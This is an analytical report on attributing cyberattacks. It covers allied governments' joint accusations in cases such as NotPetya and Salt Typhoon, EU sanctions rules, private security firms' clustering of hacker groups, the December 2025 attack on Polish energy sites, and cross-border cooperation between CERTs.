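3. Each ally checks the case against its own evidence or takes it on trust. Australia collects intelligence from its partners in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand) and from other like-minded countries. Its cyber ambassador said in 2021 that it then tries to get as close as possible to proof beyond reasonable doubt.
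4. Lawyers, officials and ministers settle the wording. In Germany, an ally's request to join an accusation can start the procedure. The security agencies gather technical information while the foreign office consults other governments, and every ministry involved must agree to the result.
5. The governments publish on the same day or soon afterwards, usually each in its own words.

Having more allied governments sign an attribution makes it more reliable only if they verify the intelligence they receive. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung points out that many lack the capacity to do this. Waiting for more governments to join also delays the attribution.

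### Four cases

| | NotPetya | Microsoft Exchange | Viasat | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 27 June 2017 | Public from 2 March 2021 | 24 February 2022 | Since at least 2021 |
| Joint attribution | 15–16 February 2018 | 19 July 2021 | 10 May 2022 | 27 August 2025 |
| Delay | 7½ months | 4½ months | 11 weeks | About 4 years |
| Accused | Russia | China | Russia | China and three Chinese companies |
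| Who joined | Five governments attributed it and eight supported them | Five Eyes and Norway, with weaker EU and NATO statements | Five Eyes and the EU, among others | Agencies from 13 countries |
| Evidence released at the time | Almost none | Technical advisories, and criminal charges over other hacks | Little beyond what companies had already published | A 37-page technical advisory |
| Reply | "Russophobic campaign" | Demand for evidence | Routine denial of such operations | Routine denial of such operations |

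NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and Russia's own oil company Rosneft. It displayed a ransom demand but was designed to destroy data. Someone who judged it by the ransom demand would have blamed criminals. A government might make the opposite mistake about the power company.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within a week. The CIA reached the same conclusion with high confidence in November 2017, according to press reports cited by The Washington Times (2018). The British Foreign Office announced its attribution on 15 February 2018. The United States, Denmark and several other countries joined within 24 hours (Maurer, 2018). The allies therefore spent at least some of the delay deciding what to say rather than finding out who was responsible.

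Their statements differed in strength. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible", and ministers went further and blamed the Kremlin, citing "the broader context". The Australian Government (2018) relied on its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with the British and American governments. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), said only that "actors in Russia" had developed the malware. GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack* reports and supports the conclusions of the agency's partners but states no finding of New Zealand's own. GCSB's director said that those partners had "credible intelligence", according to RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018).

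The Kremlin said there was no proof for the accusation, and the governments had published hardly any. Detailed evidence came in October 2020, when US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. By 2022 Canada had dropped its earlier caution, and the Government of Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) lists NotPetya among Russia's attacks.

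#### One day, several accusations

In the Exchange hack, intruders broke into email servers around the world through flaws in Microsoft's software. On 19 July 2021, many newspapers reported that the United States and its allies had jointly accused China. *The 19th of July* (Soesanto, 2021) compared the governments' statements and found much less agreement than the headlines suggested.

| Government or organisation | What it said about the Exchange hack |
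|---|---|
| Australia and Canada | China's Ministry of State Security was responsible |
| United States | Hackers affiliated with the ministry were responsible (high confidence) |
| United Kingdom and New Zealand | Chinese state-sponsored actors were responsible |
| Norway | The hackers who used the flaws against its parliament operated from China |
| EU | The activity came from Chinese territory |
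| NATO | It acknowledged the accusations by the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada |
| Japan | Nothing |

The EU said the attack came "from Chinese territory", which did not mean that China's government was responsible, since criminals could have carried it out. Japan probably ignored the Exchange attack because it had only 194 of the about 167,000 vulnerable servers worldwide. However, it published its own judgment that the Chinese government was very likely behind a different group, APT40.

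APT40 appears in several of the statements, although it had little publicly known activity in Europe. The United States had charged four alleged members of the group that day over hacks between 2011 and 2018. Soesanto infers that Washington used anger over the Exchange hacks to win support for the case on which it had the best evidence. He cannot prove this, but it would explain why the EU's declaration mentioned a group that barely concerned most member states.

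The White House also accused China of employing criminal hackers who extorted companies for their own profit. Only Australia made a similar complaint. Such cases are awkward for a coalition because a hacker who works for a ministry may also attack companies without its knowledge, so allies could agree on who the hacker was and still disagree about whether a state was behind a particular attack.

Norway summoned the Chinese ambassador. China's embassy replied that it was waiting for evidence and opposed baseless allegations. The United States published technical advice on Chinese hacking methods with its statement, but it did not announce charges against two men over the Exchange campaign itself until July 2025.

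#### Faster accusations in wartime

An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukrainian customers lost their connections, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. On 10 May the Five Eyes countries and the EU blamed Russia. This time the EU named the Russian government instead of referring only to Russian territory. Its members had less reason to avoid naming the government because the war made Russia's motive obvious and the attack had damaged services inside the EU.

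Most of the published technical evidence came from Viasat and private researchers, who had described the intrusion and the data-wiping program in March. The governments said they were confident that Russia was responsible, but added little evidence that outsiders could check.

The United States and the United Kingdom had acted much faster just before the invasion. On 15 February floods of internet traffic disrupted Ukrainian banks, and three days later both governments blamed the GRU. American officials said they had seen machines known to belong to the agency sending large amounts of traffic to Ukraine. Allies can evidently accuse a culprit within days when they are already watching it. They would probably lack that advantage with an unknown criminal gang or an AI agent.

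#### Warnings that name a culprit

The hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into the routers that carry telephone companies' customer traffic and stole a huge number of call records. They targeted more than 80 countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Insurance Journal cites. US agencies had publicly linked the intrusions to China by November 2024. The US issued the joint advisory of August 2025 with the other Five Eyes members and with the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.

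The advisory accused three Chinese technology companies, Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, of supplying China's intelligence services with products and services. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says the advisory draws on investigations in multiple countries, which is a better basis for a joint finding than one government's summary. Dutch intelligence services said their own information confirmed parts of the advisory.

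Network operators could test the technical half of the advisory by searching their routers for the indicators of compromise and altered settings it described. A match would show that the same intruders had been there, but not that the three companies worked for Chinese intelligence. Readers had to trust the signatories on that point. Kenny (2020), in *Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations*, complains that official statements often blur the distinction between linking an attack to a group and linking the group to a state.

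On 23 April 2026, British, American, Australian and other agencies published another warning of this type, about networks of hacked home routers, webcams and similar devices. According to NSA (2026), several "China-nexus" groups use these networks to hide where their attacks come from. Many hackers share each network, the owners still use their devices, and the networks change so often that a fixed list of them is little use. If the power company traced its intruder to one of these devices, it would still not know which group was responsible.

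"China-nexus" is a looser term than "Chinese government", and the advisory's main purpose was to help defenders. Agencies could issue the same kind of warning about a criminal group or a runaway AI agent, describing how it operates before anyone has settled who is responsible for it. Such a warning could come much earlier than a diplomatic accusation.

### Unanimity and sanctions in the EU

The EU has 27 members with very different intelligence services. Soesanto explains that member governments do not want to share secrets with 26 others or give up control of foreign policy. Guidelines from 2019 allow a coordinated attribution at EU level, but attribution remains a national decision. All 27 governments must agree before the EU publishes one.

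One EU member can prompt a joint declaration. In 2021 Germany publicly blamed Russia for Ghostwriter, a hacking campaign against German politicians, and then took the matter to the EU, which issued a declaration. Because members must agree on the wording, it tends to be what the most reluctant government will accept. Nine of the 27 members did not mention the EU's declaration on the Microsoft Exchange hack on the Twitter accounts of their foreign ministries or EU missions. Estonia and Romania went further and endorsed parts of the Five Eyes' accusations.

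A declaration is easier to adopt than sanctions. Diplomats in the EU's cyber working group agree on a text, and the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, adopts it unless someone objects. Sanctions must also pass through a group of foreign policy specialists and a committee of ambassadors.

Sanctions also require better evidence than public statements do. A statement can blame a country in general terms, but sanctions that freeze assets or ban travel must name a person or organisation. Those listed can challenge this in the EU's courts, which since the Kadi case of 2013 have required a sufficiently solid factual basis for each listing. A government that wants sanctions must therefore let judges examine some of its evidence, or find public evidence that supports the same conclusion.

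The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020, against six people and three organisations. One of the organisations was the GRU unit that the EU held responsible for the NotPetya attack three years earlier. Sanctioning the unit did not formally attribute the attack to Russia, because the EU's sanctions decision separates punishing an attacker from holding a state responsible. The EU can therefore also sanction a criminal gang without first deciding whether a government is behind it.

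### What the statements achieve

There is little evidence that joint statements deter attacks. EU Cyber Direct's *Accountability in cyberspace* describes the effects of joint attributions and targeted sanctions as limited, and the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* finds little sign that state hacking is declining. Neither observation is conclusive, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the statements. But Russia attacked Viasat four years after the NotPetya accusation, and Salt Typhoon kept operating after the Exchange statements, so any deterrent effect was too weak to stop these major operations.

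The case that coordinated attributions persuade outsiders is no stronger. Most signatories already belonged to the same alliances, and even some of them would not repeat the central accusation in the Exchange case. A neutral government without its own intelligence learns that many Western countries agree, but not why. In 2021 the United States accepted that accusers should, where feasible, publish enough for others to corroborate their claims, but it denied that international law requires this. Eichensehr (2020) argues that it should.

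Joint statements seem most useful for preparing a common response. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says public attribution lets allies coordinate diplomatic, legal or economic measures. Acting together also makes it harder for the accused to retaliate against one country. The researcher Aude Géry argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Intelligence* that attribution can be a first step towards military cyber operations. If so, a mistaken joint attribution could do much more harm than a mistaken one by a single government.

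### If the first government were wrong

Whether an ally could catch a mistake depends on what it knew before it joined. In an invented example, the first government has an 80 per cent chance of having named the right culprit. An ally then checks the finding against its own evidence, using a method that would confirm nine out of ten correct findings but also two out of ten wrong ones. If the ally confirms the finding, the chance that it is right rises to about 95 per cent:

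(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

An ally that reads only the first government's summary is about as likely to accept a wrong finding as a right one. Its signature therefore leaves the chance that the finding is right at 80 per cent, and so would ten more signatures from allies that had read only the summary.

Intelligence services have made this mistake before, with a claim that two governments held but that came from a single informant. An Iraqi code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Germany passed his reports to the United States, which presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted that he had lied.

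It is hard to measure how often allies in cyber cases have their own evidence. Kenny examined seven coordinated attributions between December 2017 and October 2019. Governments and international organisations made their own attribution 27 times and only supported someone else's 36 times. For NotPetya, five made their own and eight only supported another's. These counts may still overstate how often governments checked the evidence, since a government can adopt an ally's finding as its own. Specialists also classify the statements differently. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung thinks Japan's 2018 accusation against a Chinese group included a Japanese finding, whereas Soesanto thinks it only acknowledged what the Five Eyes had said.

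Some allies add a check by investigating for themselves. Norway investigated the break-in at its own parliament before it joined the Exchange accusations. Japanese police questioned two people who had rented servers for another hacking group, Tick, and traced that group to a Chinese military unit. An ally with its own victims has logs and witnesses that the first government may not have seen.

Separate investigations can reach the same wrong conclusion if they rely on the same misleading clues. In October 2019 the United Kingdom and the United States revealed that a group they suspected was based in Russia had been exploiting Iranian hackers' tools and servers. Investigators in several countries could each have found real traces of the Iranian hackers and blamed Iran. At least one of them would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as intercepted messages, to catch the error.

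An ally with doubts is also unlikely to announce them. It may depend on the first government for intelligence about other threats, and a public disagreement would please the accused. It can instead stay silent, express support without making a finding of its own, or choose weaker wording, as Canada did over NotPetya. Outsiders cannot tell whether such caution reflects weak evidence, trade interests or a slow bureaucracy.

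Allies sometimes disagree openly, even about whether a state is involved. In March 2018 the United Kingdom blamed criminals in Iran for stealing from universities, while the United States linked the same hackers to Iran's government. The two countries still acted together, and Britain's narrower finding gave readers a more accurate picture of what each was prepared to assert.

Each member of the coalition would be legally responsible for its own countermeasures, even if it relied on an ally's attribution. According to CCDCOE, countermeasures against the wrong country are unlawful even if the judgment behind them was reasonable.

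Governments could make joint statements more informative without publishing secrets. Each could say whether it has its own evidence, has examined an ally's evidence or is only expressing support. They could also state separately how confident they are about the hackers' identity and about a state's role, a distinction Costa Rica drew at the UN.

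## Private security firms as attributors

Security companies supplied much of the public evidence behind the allied accusations. They described the Viasat attack in detail weeks before governments blamed Russia for it. They have no treaty or mandate, but they already do much of the investigating that RAND and Microsoft wanted an independent body to do.

Private security firms came to attribute attacks because their business gives them evidence. Victims hire them after a break-in and give them access to logs and machines. Their protective software also runs on millions of computers, so they may see the same hacking tool at a bank in one country and a ministry in another.

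### How a group gets its name

Security companies seldom start by asking which state is responsible. They first look for intrusions that resemble one another, a method known as clustering. If the power company hired such a firm, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Analysts collect the intruder's malware, network addresses, working hours and methods.
2. They search their records for earlier intrusions with the same features. A tool that anyone can download counts for little, while a private tool or a reused server counts for much more.
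3. If the overlap is strong enough, they group the intrusions under a provisional label. Mandiant uses "UNC", for "uncategorised", and a number.
4. As new cases arrive, they merge the group with another, split it or give it a permanent name.
5. They may eventually link the group to a state or a criminal gang, for example because an operator's mistake exposes a real person. Some groups never get this far.

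The last two steps can take longer than a government needs. In December 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, revealed that intruders it called UNC2452 had hidden malicious code in software from the American company SolarWinds. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, but Mandiant did not merge UNC2452 into APT29, its name for a known Russian group, until a year later.

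A named group is a hypothesis that the same people carried out several attacks. If analysts put one intrusion in the wrong group, the mistake carries into every later comparison with that group. Clustering also requires past attacks to compare with, and an AI agent that had never attacked anyone would have none.

### From APT1 to the Equation Group

Mandiant made this kind of work famous in February 2013 with its report on APT1, the Chinese group behind thefts from 141 organisations. ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time.) Three years earlier the company had written that it could not determine how far China's government was involved in such intrusions, but the 2013 report named Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai, as responsible.

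Mandiant observed the intruders logging in to the computers they used for attacks 1,905 times. In more than 97 per cent of these sessions, they used Shanghai network addresses and machines set to simplified Chinese. Investigators also traced some of the operators' online identities, including one called UglyGorilla, and found a China Telecom memo about fibre-optic lines for the unit. None of this evidence showed that the hackers worked inside the unit's building, but Mandiant argued that if the unit was not responsible, a second well-funded Chinese organisation must have been doing the same work just outside its gates.

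Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators of compromise with the report, which let other organisations look for the same intruders. China's defence ministry replied that network addresses prove little because hackers often use other people's. Addresses alone do prove little, but Mandiant had combined them with other evidence. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers and identified one of them as UglyGorilla.

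In February 2015 Kaspersky published the best-known report on a Western group, the Equation Group. The group's malware could rewrite the built-in software of hard drives, which let it survive even when the computer's operating system was reinstalled. Kaspersky showed that the group had exploited two software flaws before they appeared in Stuxnet, but it did not name the NSA or any state. In 2016 the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of hacking tools. Kaspersky found that the tools used the Equation Group's unusual version of an encryption method, and The Intercept matched one tool to an NSA manual that Edward Snowden had leaked. These matches indicated that Kaspersky had been right to treat the malware as one group's work.

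Chinese companies have been more willing to name American agencies. In March 2020 Qihoo 360 attributed 11 years of intrusions to the CIA, largely by comparing the tools with CIA software that WikiLeaks had published in 2017. In 2022 another Chinese company, Pangu Lab, linked a hidden program to the Equation Group because a key from the Shadow Brokers' leak unlocked it. Anyone can reuse a tool after it leaks, so this reasoning is strongest for intrusions that happened before the leak. Pangu Lab said it had found the program in 2013, three years before the Shadow Brokers' leak.

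Many of the later Chinese reports are harder to check. Dakota Cary of the American company SentinelOne reviewed them in 2024 and found that they relied heavily on leaked US documents and seldom included the technical evidence that Western firms routinely publish. Cary works for a competitor, but readers can check these claims against the reports.

In April 2024 Qihoo 360 and China's virus response centre claimed that Volt Typhoon, which the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese government, had more in common with a ransomware gang called Dark Power. An accused state can therefore use a finding that only criminals were involved as a defence, and other governments will be reluctant to accept such a finding from that state's own companies.

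### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy computers and control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and security software blocked the malware at the plant, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team.

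Investigators agreed that the hackers had links to Russia but disagreed about which group was responsible. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, named Sandworm, a group that US prosecutors have tied to the GRU. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* names ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska pointed to Static Tundra. ThePrint reported that the FBI had linked that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, in August 2025. The UK government and the European Union later blamed Centre 16 too, in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* and *Cyber / Russia* respectively.

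| Date in 2026 | Who | Named | Confidence | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Prime Minister Donald Tusk | Possibly Russian intelligence | Not stated | None |
| 23 January | ESET | Sandworm | Medium | The malware and how it spread |
| January | Dragos | ELECTRUM | Moderate | Its work on a related incident |
| 30 January | CERT Polska | Static Tundra | Not stated | Servers, routers and traffic patterns |
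| 13 July | UK government and European Union | FSB Centre 16 | Not stated | None in the statements |

The investigators had evidence from different parts of the attack. ESET's software had blocked DynoWiper, a program that destroys data, at an energy company. ESET compared DynoWiper with another destructive program that had hit a Ukrainian financial institution in November, which ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both programs skipped certain folders and treated small files differently from large ones. The attackers had also spread DynoWiper through the Windows feature that administrators use to manage all of an organisation's computers, as Sandworm often does.

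ESET added that it knew of no other active group using such programs against targets in the EU. This argument is weak, because by the same reasoning ESET would attribute any other group's first destructive attack to Sandworm. CERT Polska thinks something like this happened with Static Tundra, since it knew of no earlier public report of that group destroying data.

CERT Polska concentrated on the hacked servers and routers the attackers had used. Using commercial traffic data and help from several intelligence companies, it found that these machines largely matched Cisco's and the FBI's descriptions of Static Tundra's network. CERT Polska also examined DynoWiper and judged its resemblance to Sandworm's programs too general to identify the author. The script that spread DynoWiper used one of Sandworm's techniques but none of its code.

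On 30 January ESET said its finding covered only the destructive stage. It had not seen how the intruders got in, and it suggested that another group might have prepared the attack. In 2025 it had confirmed that the group UAC-0099 broke into Ukrainian networks and passed them to Sandworm.

A simple handover of this kind between the two groups fits the evidence from Poland poorly, although it would allow both findings to be right. CERT Polska also found Static Tundra's infrastructure in later stages of the attack, including the connections the attackers used to deploy the destructive software. Still, it could not rule out that Sandworm took part.

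The disagreement was never publicly resolved. In June a Polish trade article, *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, reported that ESET still credited Sandworm with moderate confidence. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, still listed both possibilities at the end of July. Neither the British nor the EU statement explains why the governments preferred Centre 16.

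About a month after the attack, Poland's government could be fairly sure that a Russian state group was responsible, whichever investigator was right. Whether the group belonged to the FSB or the GRU mattered more for sanctions. ESET and Dragos appeared to confirm each other's findings, but they could have made the same mistake if both had relied on the attack's resemblance to Sandworm's earlier work. AhnLab's *January 2026 APT Group Trends Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to Sandworm, which adds little unless the South Korean company had its own evidence.

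#### The plant that suspected its contractor

Staff at a smaller heat and power plant did not realise it had been attacked. Its turbine stopped the same morning, during maintenance work, and they blamed the contractor's engineers. They told CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the team suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. A security company that had seen only this plant might have accepted the staff's explanation.

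The analysis took more than three months. The attackers had damaged the device through which they entered. The plant's staff had also reset the controllers to restart production, which shortened the outage but erased logs that held evidence of its cause.

The attackers used a different destructive script at the manufacturer, and an AI language model had probably written most of it. CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in the script and concluded that it was useless for attribution. If more intruders let AI write their code, analysts will no longer see many of the coding habits and mistakes they use for clustering. They will have to rely more on servers and traffic, or on records from the AI's developer.

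### Who speaks first and what goes unreported

In several of the best-known cases, a company named the culprit long before the victim's government did. Mandiant's APT1 report preceded the US charges by 15 months, and CrowdStrike attributed the DNC hack almost four months before the US government did. France did not formally accuse the GRU of the TV5Monde attack until April 2025, nearly ten years after FireEye traced it to a group with Russian links. But the US government blamed North Korea for the Sony attack within a month, and it attributed the SolarWinds hack before Mandiant did.

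These famous cases are not a representative sample. Grindal and colleagues' finding that private actors alone had attributed 48 of 82 incidents covers more cases, but it doesn't show who attributed each attack first. Governments may also have known earlier who was responsible without saying so publicly.

Security firms publish selectively. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined more than 600 commercial reports for *A Tale of Two Cybers*, published in the Journal of Information Technology & Politics, and found that only about 13 per cent discussed a targeted threat to civil society, such as activists or journalists, in any depth. They argue that companies favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims because these interest paying customers, while charities and activists can rarely afford the services that would detect an intrusion. This explanation is plausible, although Deibert had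 a stake in the question because his Citizen Lab specialises in the neglected cases.

Companies also hold back much of what they find. ESET says that its public report for October 2025 to March 2026 contains only a fraction of the intelligence it gives to customers. Other researchers therefore cannot tell whether a group has stopped attacking or companies have stopped publishing reports about it.

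Derian-Toth and colleagues studied public attributions of state-sponsored operations between 2015 and early 2020. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea accounted for 75 per cent of the operations, and the US government and American companies made the most attributions. Those four states do hack a great deal, but the data came from an English-language list, and American firms see most clearly what happens to their own customers. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the United States and its allies hack. An investigator who treated it as the odds that one of the four states caused a new incident would also suspect a state too readily, because the list leaves out criminals and accidents.

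### Different names for the same hackers

Security firms use different names for the group that CERT Polska identified. Cisco calls it Static Tundra, CrowdStrike calls it Berserk Bear, Microsoft calls it Ghost Blizzard and Symantec calls it Dragonfly. The Hacker News (2026) lists four other current names. The names differ partly because of branding, but also because companies see different victims and draw the boundaries of a group differently. Dragos says only that ELECTRUM overlaps with Sandworm, whereas MITRE ATT&CK treats them as two names for one group.

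Governments can add to the confusion. The British announcement in July listed six hacker-group names as aliases for Centre 16 itself, according to Holyrood. The EU said the centre controls several groups, including Turla. If the EU is right, a match with one of the six names could identify the centre, but some of the centre's operations would not match any of them.

Some names indicate the kind of actor. CrowdStrike uses "Bear" for Russian groups and "Spider" for criminals, and Microsoft uses "Blizzard" and "Tempest" in much the same way. Microsoft labels a group it has not yet classified "Storm" followed by a number. In the power company's case, a reliable match with a Spider group would quickly suggest that criminals were responsible. But anyone who uses a name like Berserk Bear repeats an accusation against Russia, even if the evidence in that case is weak.

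In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike began publishing a shared list that matches their different names for the same threat actors. Each company kept its own naming system. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* (2025) introduces the list and names Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks as future contributors. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft, CrowdStrike Partner to Bring Clarity to Threat Actor Identities* (2025), Microsoft vice president Vasu Jakkal argued that inconsistent names slow the response to attacks.

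The list should save defenders time by letting them see at once whether two warnings concern the same hackers. It could not have settled the Polish dispute, because it would show only that Static Tundra and Sandworm are different groups, not which one had broken in.

Common standards of evidence would help more with such disputes. MITRE's catalogue gives investigators a shared vocabulary for an intruder's methods, and CERT Polska used it to list each step of the Polish attack. The catalogue does not specify how much overlap justifies grouping two attacks together. In July 2025 Palo Alto Networks published its own rules, under which analysts grade the reliability of each source and can label a group as state, criminal or unknown. Derian-Toth and colleagues want universal standards of evidence and a transnational institution for attribution.

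### Customers, governments and corrections

Companies usually publish more evidence than governments do. ESET, for example, published technical fingerprints of DynoWiper and listed the arguments against its own conclusion. CERT Polska, which is not a company, also set a good example by sharing its malware samples for free. Outsiders can test such evidence regardless of who paid for it.

Who paid for an investigation still matters. The DNC hired CrowdStrike, and critics of the accusation against Russia complained that the FBI had relied on the company's copies of the servers. CrowdStrike replied that it had given the FBI its forensic evidence. Competitors who examined the malware reached the same conclusion as CrowdStrike, which answered the critics better than any assurance from the company about its own independence.

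Attribution reports are also sales material. ESET's analysis of DynoWiper ends with an offer of private intelligence reports, and Dragos recommends the kind of industrial monitoring that it sells. Both companies therefore have a reason to publish early and to make an attack sound important. They have less reason to prefer one Russian agency over another, so their commercial interests do not explain the disagreement over the attack in Poland.

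A company with customers or staff in the accused country may be tempted to stay quiet. In February 2026 Reuters reported that Palo Alto Networks had removed a link to China from a report on a global spying campaign because it feared retaliation. The published version described a state-aligned group operating from Asia. The company denied that Chinese procurement rules had influenced the wording.

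Many security companies also sell to their own governments, and they rarely expose those governments' operations. Kaspersky tells its critics that it investigates malware regardless of origin, and it did publish research on Turla in 2014, long before the EU tied that group to Centre 16. It usually describes such groups only as Russian-speaking, just as it did not name the NSA in its Equation Group report. Since 2018 it has moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland. The move may protect the data from Russian authorities, but it does not reveal which investigations the company chose not to publish.

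No rule obliges a company to correct a mistaken attribution. In December 2016 CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had infected an app used by Ukrainian artillery crews, and claimed that Ukraine had lost more than 80 per cent of one type of howitzer. After the research institute whose figures it had used objected, CrowdStrike reduced the number to between 15 and 20 per cent in March 2017, but kept its conclusion about the hackers. A mistake about a secret intrusion may go unchallenged, because often only the hackers and the victim, who is the company's customer, could recognise it.

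## Computer emergency response teams across rival states

A computer emergency response team (CERT, also called a CSIRT) helps an organisation or a country contain cyber incidents and recover from them. It can often stop an attack without knowing who is behind it. The first CERT opened in the United States in 1988, after the Morris worm crashed computers across the early internet. By 2023 Japan alone had more than 500, according to Koichiro Komiyama of the Japanese team JPCERT, who chaired the panel discussion in Digital Watch's *CSIRTs*. Many teams serve a single company, while a national team is the contact for a whole country.

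When a national team writes to its counterpart abroad, it is usually asking for help stopping an attack from that country's networks. The sender needs to know where the attacking machines are, but not who controls them. The machines' owners are often victims themselves, like the 84-year-old in Lin's hypothetical case. The rival's team can disconnect a hacked computer without admitting that its government did anything wrong.

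### One exchange between two teams

In the power company's case, the logs might show commands arriving from 14 addresses in the rival state. The company would tell its national team, which would send the rival state's team the addresses, the exact times and a sample of the traffic, and ask that team to stop the traffic and keep the records.

The message carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of handling rules maintained by FIRST, the worldwide forum of response teams. Red means that only the recipients may see the message. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter form of amber excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the security community, and clear allows publication. The sender chooses amber because the rival's team has to tell the hosting company that rents out the 14 addresses. The labels are not contracts, so a team that ignores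 them mainly risks receiving no more messages.

The hosting company finds that the addresses belong to small businesses whose web servers were hacked. It copies the disks and logs before cleaning the machines. The rival's team removes the customers' personal data and sends the relevant logs back. The logs show that the intruder controlled all 14 servers from a machine in a third country, and that the same machine had been used to break into two hospitals in the rival state. The first team can now write to the third country, and both governments have reason to doubt that either attacked the other.

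In *Effective Information Sharing for Incident Response Coordination*, Koivunen (2010) studied incidents from the viewpoint of a national response team, including malware on Finnish web servers and a long-running flood of traffic known as Allaple. Outsiders could detect incidents but had trouble finding the right person to tell. Their reports ranged from unintelligible to immediately usable because nobody had agreed on what a report should contain. Unclear laws and conflicting mandates caused misunderstandings, and a lack of trust could halt an investigation.

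### FIRST and the regional forums

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) began in 1990, after another computer worm. It grew from 492 teams in 2019 to more than 820 in over 110 countries by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Members, including CISA, Google and Samsung, discuss threats in specialist groups and exchange malware data through an automated platform.

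A team that wants to join FIRST needs a sponsor, who visits it and checks that it meets the requirements. Since August 2023, every application has had to include a written report of the visit. Candidates also assess their own procedures against a common standard.

Other members may still withhold secrets from a team that passes these checks. Serge Droz, co-author of the ICT4Peace proposal and a FIRST board member at the time, told the 2023 panel that responders typically have no confidentiality agreements with one another. They rely on personal trust, which they build largely by meeting. Droz said he would tell Komiyama, whom he knew from many board meetings, things he would tell few other people. This trust can survive a quarrel between governments, but a team may lose it when one employee leaves.

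The regional forums are smaller. APCERT, which covers Asia and the Pacific, dates from 2003 and had 33 teams from 24 countries and economies in 2023. Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau take part as separate teams with equal status. Masae Toyama of APCERT's secretariat called this very unusual and said the secretariat works hard to stay neutral. The members hold an annual exercise, to which they invite teams from Africa and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

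APCERT's members jointly monitor internet traffic, which can reveal that several countries have the same problem. Komiyama cited an insecure Korean television box that was popular in Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore. When one type of traffic rises suddenly, the monitoring project can warn each affected team without first identifying an attacker.

Response teams also cooperate through networks that follow political alliances, including NATO, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. These networks are less likely to bring rivals together.

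### Containing Conficker

In November 2008 the Conficker worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. It infected millions of computers that lacked the update, including some in the British, French and German armed forces. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 participants in the informal group that contained the worm.

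Every day, each computer infected with Conficker calculated a list of 250 domain names and contacted them for instructions. Conficker's author could control the machines by registering just one of those names. Researchers worked out the calculation, which let them predict the lists and register the names first. They directed the names to "sinkholes", servers that record which computers contact them but give no instructions.

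A second version of the worm added names ending in .cn, which researchers could not block in bulk without China's registry, CNNIC. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, recounts that staff of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, helped the researchers contact CNNIC. Members of the group had worried about getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked the names. According to some analysts, the authorities also took over names that were already registered, without checking who owned them. Researchers at Kaspersky, in Russia, helped by calculating a year's worth of names so that the American network service OpenDNS could redirect them (CircleID, 2009).

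The author responded with a version that drew on 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to help. Some wanted a court order before taking over a name that already had an owner, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Nearly all cooperated, and the group blocked the names on 1 April 2009, when the new version began to use them. A week later the author used direct connections between infected computers to install fake antivirus software that tricked people into paying for it.

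The countries cooperated less well on evidence. The group kept its sinkhole records at Georgia Tech, which competing companies accepted as a neutral site. China ran its own sinkholes, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict within the group. The conflict is understandable, because sinkhole records show an adversary which of a country's computers are easy to break into, while blocking a domain name protects those computers with few drawbacks.

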